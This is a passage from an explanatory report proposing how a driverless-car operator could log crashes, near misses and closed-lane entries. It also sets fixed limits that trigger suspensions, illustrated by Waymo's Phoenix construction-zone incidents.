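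2. Keep one record for each crash. It should give the injuries, the damage, each vehicle's movements and who or what was driving. People who don't know the software version should classify the crash.
3. Log near misses and rule violations. These include low times to collision, short post-encroachment times, hard braking by the driver behind and every entry into a closed lane. Engineers should also check a random sample of uneventful trips, because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone may not report that it entered one.
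4. Attach the software and map versions to every mile and every event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows why: it defines the recalled Waymo systems as those with software from before the release of 7 November 2024.
5. Record the link state, including the age of the latest message, whether the car used it, and how long any request for remote help waited. Compare near misses with and without a good link on the same stretch of road, since places with poor coverage may be more dangerous for other reasons.
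6. Review the data against fixed limits each day, and give a named safety officer the authority to restrict operation without approval from the commercial side.

The limits below are illustrative. An operator would set its own from the safety case, and legal reporting duties would apply as well.

| Signal | Limit | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| A car enters a closed lane | One confirmed entry | Stop driverless freeway trips in that city |
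| Entries occur in a second city | One more entry within 30 days | Stop driverless freeway trips everywhere |
| Injury crashes on one software version | 18 within 15 million miles | Suspend that version |
| Near misses when using roadside messages | Clearly more than without them on the same road | Stop using those messages |
| Cars stalled in traffic lanes | Ten at once for over two minutes | Stop new trips and send moving cars to safe stopping places |

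The limit of 18 injury crashes in 15 million miles assumes Waymo's present rate, which would produce about ten. At that rate, the fleet would reach the limit by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the rate doubled, the fleet would reach it 70 per cent of the time. The test would therefore miss many serious increases in the rate, so the operator also needs to monitor near misses and set limits on single events.

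The first limit is strict, but the Phoenix incidents support it. One car entered a construction zone on 11 April, and five more followed on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. If the company had detected the first entry promptly and stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, it would have prevented the other five. A connected fleet could close that stretch of road to all its other cars within minutes.

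Road authorities can help by sending closure notices directly to operators. California's 2026 rules already let emergency officials declare temporary no-entry areas for automated vehicles, according to Sierra Daily News. A feed of planned roadworks would have to be as current as those declarations.

The operator should also set the conditions for lifting a restriction in advance. After a construction-zone fault, engineers could replay every recorded entry into a closed lane, recreate the layouts on a test track and then drive past real closures with a person ready to take over. Showing that the new version enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 passes would take about 3,000 passes without an entry. If the supervising driver prevents an entry, that pass should count as a failure, and any further software change that affects lane choice should restart the count.
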